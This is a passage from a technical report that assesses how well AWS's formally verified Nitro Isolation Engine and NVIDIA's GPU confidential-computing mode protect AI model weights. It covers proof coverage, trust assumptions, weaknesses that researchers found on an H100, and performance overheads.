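AWS does not appear to have published an outside review of Nitro since NCC's in 2023. Wilson lists four items on a 2026 slide headed "Independent Validation of Our Claims". Only the NCC review comes from outside the company. The others are two AWS whitepapers and AWS's service terms.

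*AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more recent assessment by a Spanish government agency, the National Cryptologic Centre. The agency checked AWS's services against NATO's requirements for handling Restricted information, its lowest classification level, in a public cloud. NATO approved the findings for use by all its members. For Spain's equivalent classification, AWS also had to pass a security evaluation of its data centres in the country, so this process covered physical security, which NCC Group's review had left out.

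The approval is good evidence that AWS meets a government's security requirements for modestly sensitive information. The Spanish agency did not test AWS's claim that its staff cannot reach data on a Nitro server, so an AI company learns little from the approval about whether those staff could reach its model weights.

AWS says on its Compute Blog that it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and mathematical proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is part of the hypervisor layer that NCC excluded.

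## Mathematical proof of the isolation code

On its newest servers, AWS has moved the job of keeping virtual machines' memory separate into the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component small enough to study mathematically. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor.

AWS's engineers have proved theorems about the engine's code. A theorem holds for every input and sequence of events within its scope, whereas testers can try only some of them.

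### A small component with one job

The engine is a separation kernel, a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for minimal system software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, a June 2026 Amazon Science post by AWS's verification team, explains that a separation kernel only enforces isolation. Other software decides which virtual machines to run and how to allocate memory, so the kernel can be simple enough to prove correct.

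The original Nitro hypervisor did both jobs and, according to the post, also contained business logic, AWS-specific features and device drivers. AWS's whitepaper describes the hypervisor as having no drivers for peripheral devices, so the post may mean drivers for Nitro's own hardware.

On Graviton5 servers, the hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine and which one runs next, but it can no longer access a guest (a customer's virtual machine) directly. Instead, it must make a hypercall, a request to the more privileged software beneath it. Saidi writes that the engine controls all access to guests' memory, processor registers and input/output devices.

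The engine's most important tools are what Mulligan calls the Stage Two translation tables. A guest uses memory addresses as though it had a computer to itself. The processor looks up each address in that guest's table to find the real location, and the guest cannot reach any memory missing from the table. If the hypervisor wanted to give a guest another page (a small block of memory), the exchange would go roughly like this:

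1. The hypervisor makes a hypercall that names the guest and the page.
2. The engine checks the request, including whether another guest already has the page.
3. The engine erases anything left in the page by a previous guest.
4. The engine adds the page to the guest's table.

Without the second step, two customers could end up sharing memory. Without the third, one customer could read what another had left behind.

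This arrangement should make a bug in the rest of the hypervisor much less dangerous. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, had already used a similar strategy on Linux's KVM. They split it into a small core and a set of untrusted services, and proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, though it has verified only parts of the engine. The description is reasonable if the rest of the hypervisor can reach guests only through the engine.

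### The seL4 precedent

Much of the early work on verifying hypervisors used simplified models. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes one project that modelled Xen and another hypervisor in C. The project's researchers checked that memory was properly separated at startup and stayed that way after every permitted operation. Other researchers proved that an idealised hypervisor stopped one operating system from reading or changing another's memory. Such proofs can expose a bad design, but they may miss a bug in the real code if the model leaves it out.

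The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, went further and proved that their actual C code matched its specification. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which helps people write proofs and checks every step. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the tool by a member of AWS's team, reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of their code. They still test the unverified parts and certain assumptions that they cannot express formally.

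AWS also chose Isabelle/HOL. Only a small part of the tool's code can create a theorem, so a fault in its automated search might prevent it from finding a proof but should not make it accept an invalid one. AWS's models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in June 2026. The seL4 proof was about 250,000 lines when its developers announced it.

An ordinary laptop could check the earlier version of AWS's proof in half an hour. AWS can therefore easily recheck the proof whenever it changes the engine, although its engineers may have to repair the proof first.

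### What AWS proved about each function

AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a restricted form of Rust that omits some advanced features that are difficult to reason about. Rust is a programming language designed to prevent many common memory errors. The team defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle's logic so it could treat each function in the engine as a mathematical object.

Every function has a contract made up of a precondition, which describes the states in which other code may call the function, and a postcondition, which describes the state the function must leave behind. AWS proves "total correctness", meaning that if the function is called in any state that satisfies the precondition, it finishes and the result satisfies the postcondition.

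Amazon Science gives the example of a guest's virtual processor that sends the engine a request to turn itself on. A processor must already be on to send this request, so the contract requires the engine to return an "AlreadyOn" error and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement rules out a function that returns the right error but also overwrites another guest's memory.

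To prove that a function meets its contract, the team calculates its weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code is sure to work. Suppose a function adds two numbers, x and y, and stores the result in eight bits, which can hold values up to 255. The weakest precondition is then:

`x + y ≤ 255`

If the contract guarantees that each number is at most 100, the sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If the contract allows numbers up to 200, the proof fails, and the engineers have to correct either the code or the contract.

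These contracts establish three of the properties that AWS advertises:

- **Functional correctness:** each verified function does what its specification requires.
- **Absence of runtime errors:** the code never hits an error that would halt it.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.

A Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, and several of them may run the engine at once. A function that works on one core can fail if another core changes the same data halfway through, so programmers use locks to make the cores take turns. The main proof is in Isabelle, but AWS proved its locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. An auditor would need to see how the lock proofs fit with the main proof. The Amazon Science post doesn't cover the team's wider approach to concurrent code, which is left for a future post.

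### Confidentiality as noninterference

A function can meet its specification and still leak a secret if the specification permits the leak. AWS therefore proved confidentiality and integrity separately. The team wrote a simpler, high-level description of the engine in which each hypercall is a single step, linked it mathematically to the detailed contracts, and then proved a form of noninterference for this description.

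Noninterference concerns what an observer can learn. Two states of a system are indistinguishable if everything the observer can see is the same in both. If `s ~ t` means that states s and t are indistinguishable, noninterference requires the following of every step:

`if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)`

Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines. In a version with one secret bit, machines A and B each have a public register, which the observer can see, and a private register, which the observer cannot. Both public registers hold 0. A's private register also holds 0, but B's holds 1.

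| Program run on both machines | A afterwards | B afterwards | Can the observer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Public 0, private 0 | Public 0, private 1 | No |
| Flip the private bit | Public 0, private 1 | Public 0, private 0 | No |
| If the private bit is 1, set the public register to 1 | Public 0, private 0 | Public 1, private 1 | Yes |

The second program satisfies noninterference, but the third violates it, because an observer who sees a 1 in the public register after it runs knows that the secret bit was 1. The program never copied the secret, so a rule against copying private data would not have prevented this leak.

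On a Graviton5 server, the secret could be any bit of a guest's private memory, and the observer might be another guest. Becker, Chong and colleagues, who described the work at the theorem-proving conference ITP 2026, call their definition of the observer "expansive". According to Mulligan's announcement, the engine separates guests from the hypervisor and from one another.

If no single step can make two indistinguishable states distinguishable, no sequence of steps can either, so the team doesn't have to examine every possible history of a server.

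Strict noninterference would make a cloud server useless, because guests have to send out results and the hypervisor has to know some things about each guest to manage it. AWS's theorem therefore has exceptions for permitted disclosures. If a guest deliberately publishes its own secret bit, machines A and B will look different afterwards, but under the theorem this is not a leak.

The list of permitted disclosures matters to a customer with valuable model weights. If it allowed the hypervisor to request a page of guest memory, the theorem could be true and still offer no protection from AWS. Migration is one operation to check, because it copies a running virtual machine's memory to another server, and Amazon Science includes it among the tasks that the hypervisor still manages. NCC's reviewers reported in 2023 that staff had no command for migrating a running machine. AWS may migrate machines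 automatically and encrypt the copy, but Amazon Science does not explain how the engine handles migration.

Integrity is simpler. AWS proved that operations on one guest do not affect another guest's private state, so one customer could not use them to alter another's model weights in memory, for example.

### The compiler and the processor

All of these theorems depend on assumptions. Saidi names two: that the Rust compiler is correct and that the hardware is correct.

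A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. AWS's proof covers only the source code. If a compiler bug removed the check on whether a memory page was already assigned to another guest, the proof would still hold but the server would be unsafe. This is unlikely to happen by accident to such a central check, because AWS also tests the engine extensively. A deliberately altered compiler is a more serious concern for anyone who distrusts AWS, since AWS builds the software.

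Engineers can avoid this assumption by proving properties of the machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports such proofs for the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. The proofs cover code for 64-bit Arm processors, the same broad type as Graviton5. A hypervisor would require a more elaborate model, because it controls translation tables and other privileged parts of the processor that an encryption library never touches. Even so, the project suggests that AWS could eventually remove the compiler from its list of assumptions.

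The hardware assumption is harder to remove. The team's proof includes a specification of the Graviton5 processor's behavior. If the real chip behaves differently, for example by letting a guest read an address missing from its table, the engine can work correctly and still fail to protect guests. The team also ran conformance tests using code generated from its specifications. These tests can reveal differences between the specifications and the real system, but they cannot show that there are none.

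The specification could also be wrong. Isabelle checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but people have to judge whether a definition of "private" covers everything a customer wants to keep private.

### Parts of the engine without a proof

AWS has not finished verifying the engine. Becker and colleagues gave the most exact account of the proof's coverage in their 2026 paper:

| Part of the engine | Covered by the proof? |
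|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Yes |
| Turning guests' virtual processors on and off | Yes |
| Various utility hypercalls | Yes |
| Handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access fails | Partly |
| Management of PCI devices | Not yet |
| Virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to guests | Not yet |

AWS's other descriptions are often broader. Mulligan's December 2025 announcement said that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", including abort handling. Saidi writes that isolation is assured across all possible system behaviours, though later in the post he says that the proof covers the hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. AWS's product page for Nitro mentions no limits and says that the engine enforces isolation and "proves it with mathematical assurances".

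An unverified part can also weaken the guarantees for the verified parts. A contract guarantees a function's result only if the function starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. If a bug in the unverified device code left a translation table in a state that the contracts rule out, a verified hypercall might do something unsafe even though its proof is correct.

### Why PCI devices matter

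The gap in PCI coverage matters for AI because most accelerators are PCI devices. Their direct memory access (DMA) requests bypass the processor, so it does not check them against the guest's translation table.

On Arm servers, a separate component called the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU) does this job. Arm's white paper on enterprise virtualization describes how the SMMU translates addresses and protects memory from accelerators and other devices connected over PCIe. Software has to configure which memory the SMMU lets each device use. Linaro's *KVM PCIe/MSI Passthrough on Arm/Arm64* explains that a device's access fails if there is no entry for the address it requests.

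Suppose one customer on a server has an accelerator and another has an ordinary virtual machine. The first customer shuts down its machine, and the engine gives some of the freed memory to the second. If the software fails to remove the old entries from the SMMU, the accelerator can still reach that memory. The next customer to rent the accelerator might be able to use it to read the second customer's data, even though every translation table in the processor is correct.

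Interrupts are signals that devices send to processors, for example to report that a transfer has finished. Sending one to the wrong guest would probably disrupt that guest's work without revealing anyone's memory. But the code that handles interrupts is part of the engine, so a severe bug in it could have wider effects.

The PCI gap also affects servers without accelerators, because Nitro's network and storage cards connect over PCIe and move data by DMA. Every Graviton5 guest that uses a Nitro disk or network card therefore depends partly on code that AWS had tested but not proved correct as of the 2026 paper. The firmware on those cards is outside the engine.

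### No known accelerator instance uses Graviton5

InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* lists two available types of Graviton5 instance: M9g, for general use, and M9gd, which adds fast local drives. It also reports that AWS planned to add C9g and R9g later in 2026, for work that needs more computing power or memory. None of these four types has an accelerator, so for now the question of accelerators is mostly about the future.

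AWS has announced the engine only for Graviton5, although Wilson describes its white paper on one of his slides as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads". The accelerator servers whose main processors AWS or others have identified, including those for Trainium2, H100 and GB200, use Intel, AMD or NVIDIA processors instead. The engine is therefore very unlikely to protect the main memory of any server on which customers currently run large models.

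The engine may still help AI companies with work that runs on ordinary processors. AI agents often write and run code, and a company may want strong isolation between that code and other customers' data. InfoQ reports that Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its AI agents. A company could also run its own key service on an M9g instance, where the engine would protect the keys to its model weights. The engine would not protect the weights once they reached an accelerator server.

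### Timing

An observer can sometimes learn a secret by timing a program. Suppose a program on machines A and B changes neither register, but takes one millisecond if the secret bit is 0 and two if it is 1. The public registers still match afterwards, so the program satisfies noninterference as defined above, but an observer can work out the bit from the running time.

A noninterference theorem can rule out this leak only if the model treats time as visible to the observer. The Amazon Science post describes each hypercall as one indivisible step, and neither it nor the paper by Becker and colleagues mentions timing. AWS has therefore probably not modelled timing here, since it has reported such proofs elsewhere. Its Nitro whitepaper, for example, describes a formal proof that secrets have a negligible effect on the timing of its encryption library s2n-tls.

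It would be understandable for AWS's proof to leave out timing, because many timing leaks come from the processor. Two programs that share a cache can slow each other down, and each can infer something about the other from the delay. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary hardware and operating systems isolate programs too weakly to prevent such attacks, and that stronger isolation needs hardware support. AWS's main defence is to avoid sharing processor cores between customers. This is a sensible precaution, but it is a separate measure, and the proof does not show that it works.

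### Whether the proved code is the code running

Even a complete proof would protect customers only if AWS's servers ran the code that it covers. A customer would need to confirm several things:

1. The μRust code in the proof matches the engine's source code.
2. AWS built the machine code from that source.
3. The customer's server started that machine code and has not replaced it since.

An auditor with the source code and proofs could check the first, but would need a reproducible build process to check the second. AWS has not announced one for the engine.

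Nitro's secure boot helps with the third, because a server will start only hypervisor software that AWS has signed. But the customer cannot see the result of that check. AWS's attestation documents for its instances contain no measurement of the hypervisor, and AWS can update the hypervisor while a guest is running. Saidi promises that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but a customer has no technical way to tell whether a server is running the proved version, a newer version whose proof is unfinished, or something else.

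The proof therefore protects best against mistakes and against people who can change the hypervisor but not the engine. AWS as a company could still sign a different engine, and the theorems would not apply to it.

### What outsiders have received

AWS initially said that customers would be able to review the engine. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026) reported that they would have access to both the implementation and the proofs. When the engine became generally available in June, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the source code and proofs available to "third parties". There is no sign that it has done so.

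In the meantime, AWS has released a white paper on the engine, which Wilson's slides describe as open for public review. It also open-sourced AutoCorrode, the library of tools it built for reasoning about μRust, in 2025. At PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, members of the team taught a tutorial with about two hours of exercises in which participants worked on proofs using examples from the engine.

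Researchers can use this material to judge whether AWS's methods are sound, and the expertise of the people involved makes a basic error less likely. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, co-wrote the ITP paper, but because he worked on the project, his involvement is no substitute for an independent review. Without the full proof, outsiders cannot confirm that Isabelle accepts it or see exactly which disclosures it permits.

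If AWS released everything, reviewers could easily rerun the proof, but they would spend most of their time on the definitions that Isabelle accepts without proof, such as the model of the processor and the description of what an observer can see. Chaudhuri and colleagues published their Signal proofs and reported that about 26,000 lines of definitions had to be trusted. AWS has given only a combined total of 330,000 lines for its definitions and proofs. It has also not said whether "third parties" would mean anyone or only auditors that it chooses.

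## NVIDIA's encrypted GPUs, examined and measured from outside

NVIDIA's GPUs are easier for outsiders to study than AWS's proofs, which they cannot rerun until AWS releases them. A research group can run its own H100 server, act as the cloud operator, and inspect what passes between the main processor and the GPU. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, did this for NVIDIA's GPU-CC mode. Other groups have measured how much the mode slows AI models down.

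GPU-CC works only alongside a confidential VM, which AWS almost certainly does not offer on its H100 servers.

### From reset to the first encrypted transfer

Nertney and Mandakolathur outline the start-up sequence in their white paper for NVIDIA, and Gu and colleagues fill in many of the details. On an H100 it runs roughly as follows:

1. The host's administrator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU so that the setting takes effect.
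2. The GPU starts its security processors one after another. They run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. On some boards, a separate chip outside the GPU also checks the earliest firmware.
3. A firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected region of its memory.
4. The host starts a confidential VM and assigns the GPU to it. NVIDIA's driver inside the VM then agrees on a secret with the GPU through a standard protocol called SPDM. Each side can calculate the secret from the messages they exchange, but an eavesdropper cannot.
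5. Software in the VM requests a signed report from the GPU and checks it.
6. If the report is satisfactory, the VM marks the GPU as ready and the driver starts accepting work.
7. The VM and the GPU exchange data in encrypted form.
8. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run only after the check in step 5 succeeds. But NVIDIA (2025) explains in its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* that users can also set the ready flag by hand. A careless customer could therefore send model weights to a GPU that nobody has checked.

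The driver and the GPU derive all their encryption keys from the secret in step 4. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100. Six protect communication with the GPU's control processor, and six protect work sent to a security processor called SEC2. The remaining 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine uses separate keys for the operating system's drivers and for ordinary applications, with a different key for each direction, so an attacker who obtained one key could read only part of the traffic.

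### The GPU's certificates and report

NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates that links this key to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the unit that provisions GPUs, and the individual device. The device's fused key signs the fifth certificate, which certifies a separate attestation key.

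The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its early firmware. If someone managed to load different firmware, the GPU would derive a different key, which would not match the existing certificate.

The attestation key signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of something that affects security, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The customer's checking software downloads NVIDIA's list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. To stop a compromised driver from supplying a complete but fake chain, the software ignores the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

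GPU-CC fills a gap in AWS's attestation, which almost certainly does not measure the accelerator's firmware. The accelerator signs a measurement of its own firmware with a key that the cloud operator does not hold. The customer instead depends heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the correct hashes and runs the revocation service. If NVIDIA signed malicious firmware and listed its hash as correct, every check would pass.

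The customer needs evidence about the confidential VM as well. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements before the customer releases secrets such as the key to a model's weights. The service must also confirm that both come from the same machine. These checks normally run once, at start-up, so they do not slow down individual requests.

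### Moving data through a shared buffer

The processor does not let the GPU read a confidential VM's private memory. Data therefore has to pass through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a "bounce buffer"), an area of main memory that the VM shares with the rest of the machine.

To load a block of weights, NVIDIA's software encrypts the block inside the VM and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it, and stores the plaintext in the GPU's protected memory. Results return in the opposite direction. A hypervisor that reads the buffer, or a technician who taps the PCIe link, should get only ciphertext.

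The encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, gives each message a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also keep a counter that goes up with every message. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the receiver's counter will have increased, so the tag will no longer match.

The GPU also has to stop programs running on it from leaking data. Once a computing unit has accessed protected memory, the hardware prevents it from accessing anything outside that memory. Copy engines can write outside protected memory, but they encrypt whatever they take from it.

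NVIDIA's documents conflict on how long the keys last. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that NVIDIA's software can replace the keys automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. In the notes, NVIDIA warns that an attacker could collect ciphertext over time in the eight-GPU mode and try to break the encryption. A customer who wanted new keys had to shut down the confidential VM and start another.

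### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

GPU-CC encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU on both generations. The main difference is in the NVLink traffic between GPUs.

On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for models that need several GPUs. The operator assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential VM. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it removed encryption from NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, to improve performance. No other customer shares this connection, but someone with physical access to it could see the intermediate results of a model's calculations in plaintext.

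Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still limited each confidential VM to one GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who had tried to connect eight GPUs learned that the feature would come in a later release. The user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590.

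| Data | Hopper H100 and H200 | Blackwell B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Between main processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's memory | Behind a firewall, probably in plaintext | Behind a firewall, probably in plaintext |
| Between GPUs in one server | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Directly between GPU and network card | Not supported | Not supported |

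Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid, describes data in a B200's memory as encrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell adds encryption. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that GPU-CC protects GPU memory with a firewall instead of encryption, including on Blackwell's B300.

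NVIDIA's documents mostly support Yin and Wang. The release notes mention memory encryption for only one GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips they describe as external. The B200's entry has no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion. But when they explain how the encryption works, they cover only data entering or leaving the GPU.

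Whether the memory is encrypted matters little against a hostile hypervisor, because the firewall should block it either way. It matters more against someone who opens the chip package and probes the memory inside. NVIDIA says GPU-CC isn't meant to stop such sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

NVIDIA plans to replace the staging buffer with direct access. A standard called TDISP would let a confidential VM give the GPU access to its private memory, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Both the processor and the GPU must support this. Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still used staging buffers on both generations. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

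### Scanning the registers of an H100

NVIDIA has published the source code of its main GPU driver, which controls the GPU from the operating system, and of a second driver that manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU. Gu and colleagues added code to both to record each message and the key that protected it. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is closed, so they replaced the encryption library it uses, OpenSSL, with a modified version and recorded CUDA's calls to it. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

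Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. The team could assign only one GPU to a confidential VM because their system did not yet support the eight-GPU mode.

A host normally controls a GPU through a 16-megabyte window of registers, some of which an attacker might use to change settings or read data. To test the firewall, the team wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with GPU-CC off and then with it on.

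| Response | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With GPU-CC on, the number of fields that returned a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall exists and covers nearly everything. It does not show that the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA does not publish what most of them do. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, so many of the 1,042 may hold only harmless data, such as temperature readings. The program only read the registers, so the experiment did not test whether a host could write to any of them. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA what the exposed registers are for.

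### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

The team found that the VM and the GPU exchange data along six paths, each with its own software and format. Most of this software is older than GPU-CC, and NVIDIA had to adapt each path separately.

| Path | What it carries | What someone controlling the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | The driver's instructions and the GPU's replies | Can read and alter unencrypted headers and queue positions |
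| Transfers through the control processor | Small blocks of data that the driver reads or writes | Can estimate a block's size from the time taken |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Can see when the GPU logs a new fault |
| Unified memory | Instructions for managing memory shared by processor and GPU | Can see and alter parts of the channel used for set-up |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to erase GPU memory | Can read the instructions and alter the signals that they are complete |
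| CUDA | Weights, prompts, results and the programs that process them | Unknown |

The command path has the clearest leak. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the header in plaintext, along with pointers that show which command comes next. An attacker first has to find these structures in the machine's memory. This is easy because a table of their locations begins with its own address, so the attacker can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains that page's own address.

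The headers include the number of pieces a command occupies, and Gu and colleagues found that a number above one often reveals the type of command. An attacker could therefore follow what the driver is doing without decrypting anything. The attacker might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by altering the pointers. The team recommends encrypting the headers and pointers as well.

To measure the timing leak, they recorded 4,394 transfers through the control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer can tell a large transfer from a small one, though not what it contains. These are small transfers that the driver makes while managing the GPU. Most of a model's weights should travel through the copy engines instead, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether timing would reveal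 the size of a prompt.

Memory scrubbing erases data from GPU memory that a program no longer needs. The driver signs its scrubbing instructions, so an attacker cannot change them to spare a particular region. But the GPU's completion signal has no protection. An attacker might be able to forge it and falsely report to the driver that the GPU had erased the memory. The team did not demonstrate this, and the attacker would still need to get past the firewall to read the remaining data.

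These findings mostly expose information about the GPU's activity, which may help an attacker guess what kind of work it is doing. None of them gave the team a customer's weights or prompts.

### The closed CUDA path

The CUDA path matters most to an AI company because it carries the weights and prompts, but it is also the path that Gu and colleagues could not assess. They saw CUDA collect encryption keys from the driver and call OpenSSL, then inferred how a sound design would use those keys. They label this inference as speculation.

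Two performance studies provide further evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the main processor and recorded 17,505 OpenSSL decryption calls, which decrypted 8.44 gibibytes in total. When Yin and Wang turned off the processor's special instructions for AES encryption, transfers to and from the GPU slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

Both results are what one would expect if CUDA encrypts bulk transfers, and they make it very unlikely that NVIDIA sends weights across the link in plaintext. They don't show whether CUDA protects every small structure it sends alongside the bulk data. The leaks the team found in the paths with open drivers were in small structures.

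### NVIDIA's response and what outsiders can verify

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publishing. They do not mention a reply, a fix or an explanation of the exposed registers. They noticed that newer drivers sign scrubbing instructions with a dedicated key, whereas older ones reused a key from another path. The newer drivers also create a key that could encrypt those instructions, but do not use it yet. NVIDIA may have made these changes because of the report or for its own reasons.

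Because NVIDIA had opened part of the system's code and the researchers controlled the machine it ran on, they could confirm that a firewall exists, identify the keys, and find weaknesses that NVIDIA's white paper does not mention. Researchers cannot examine a Nitro server in this way.

However, the team could not see inside the GPU. They could not read its firmware, and they could not determine which of its processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA engineers named one in a talk and the company's patents named another. This makes no difference to security if both processors behave correctly, but outsiders cannot check that they do. The team also studied only the H100, so some of the leaks may not exist on Blackwell.

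### What the protection costs

Customers are more likely to use GPU-CC if it does not slow their models much. Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements of this slowdown on current hardware, using a server with Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each job twice with the same disks and GPUs, once in a confidential VM with GPU-CC on and once with both protections off.

They work for the vendor Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is low. They state that they did not test whether the protection works. But they report their bad results in detail along with the good ones, and describe their set-up closely enough for others to repeat the tests.

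| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU with standard SGLang software | 34–39% less output |
| Inference on one GPU with patched SGLang | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% in the worst case |
| Inference on four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% less output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% more time per step |
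| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Asad and Grunseid summarise these results as a loss of 1–3% for well-configured inference and 30–40% for avoidable configurations. "Avoidable" is fair, because patches removed the larger loss, but a new customer may still experience it. The 34–39% loss came from an unmodified release of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and the patches were not yet standard when they wrote in June 2026.

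### 181 launches

Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication, because the GPU calculates at almost the same speed with GPU-CC on. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the main processor sends the GPU a series of launches, each an instruction to run one small program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it, because the instruction must cross an encrypted channel.

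To see how this adds up, they built a simplified language model with 36 layers. Each layer needed five matrix multiplications, and one more at the end produced the scores for choosing the next token:

`36 × 5 + 1 = 181 launches`

`181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2,170 microseconds`

The extra launch time alone should therefore add about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. They then ran the model both with the processor sending all 181 launches separately and with a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole series that the GPU can replay after a single launch.

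| Method | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

Without protection, grouping the launches cut the time by only about 5%, because the GPU was already calculating for most of each step. With protection, it cut the time by about 59%.

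The simple formula of 181 launches at 12 microseconds each explains less than 60% of the 3,714-microsecond gap between the two results for separate launches. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs connected. The test is strong evidence that grouping launches removes nearly all the slowdown, but the formula only roughly predicts its size.

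The formula worked better for vLLM, another popular serving program. vLLM groups launches into a recording but breaks it at every attention layer, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. This left about 185 launches per step for the tested model, so the formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured figure was 2.28. With eight requests running together, output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The extra time per step is fixed, so it matters less when a server handles more requests at once and each step takes longer.

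### Waiting for the next token

SGLang's large loss had another cause. After each step, the GPU sends its chosen token back to the main processor. SGLang normally lets the GPU begin the next step during this copy. With GPU-CC on, the copy goes through the staging buffer, and the software has to wait for it to finish. In Asad and Grunseid's test with 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 74% of the time with GPU-CC off and 57% with it on.

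The patch hands the copy to a separate worker thread so the rest of the program can continue. Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM on a B300, where a feature meant to save time by overlapping work made the protected server slower. Turning the feature off recovered 57% of the lost performance, and a worker thread recovered up to 92%. Yin and Wang work at Phala, another confidential-computing company, and most of their figures come from single runs. But the explanation is more convincing because the two teams reached it using different software on different GPUs.

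Loading a model can also take much longer. Yin and Wang measured ordinary transfers to a protected B300 at about a fifth of normal speed. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the standard method and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to use several encrypted channels in parallel. The delay occurs only when a server starts, so it matters most to companies that often start new servers or switch models.

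### Several GPUs and training

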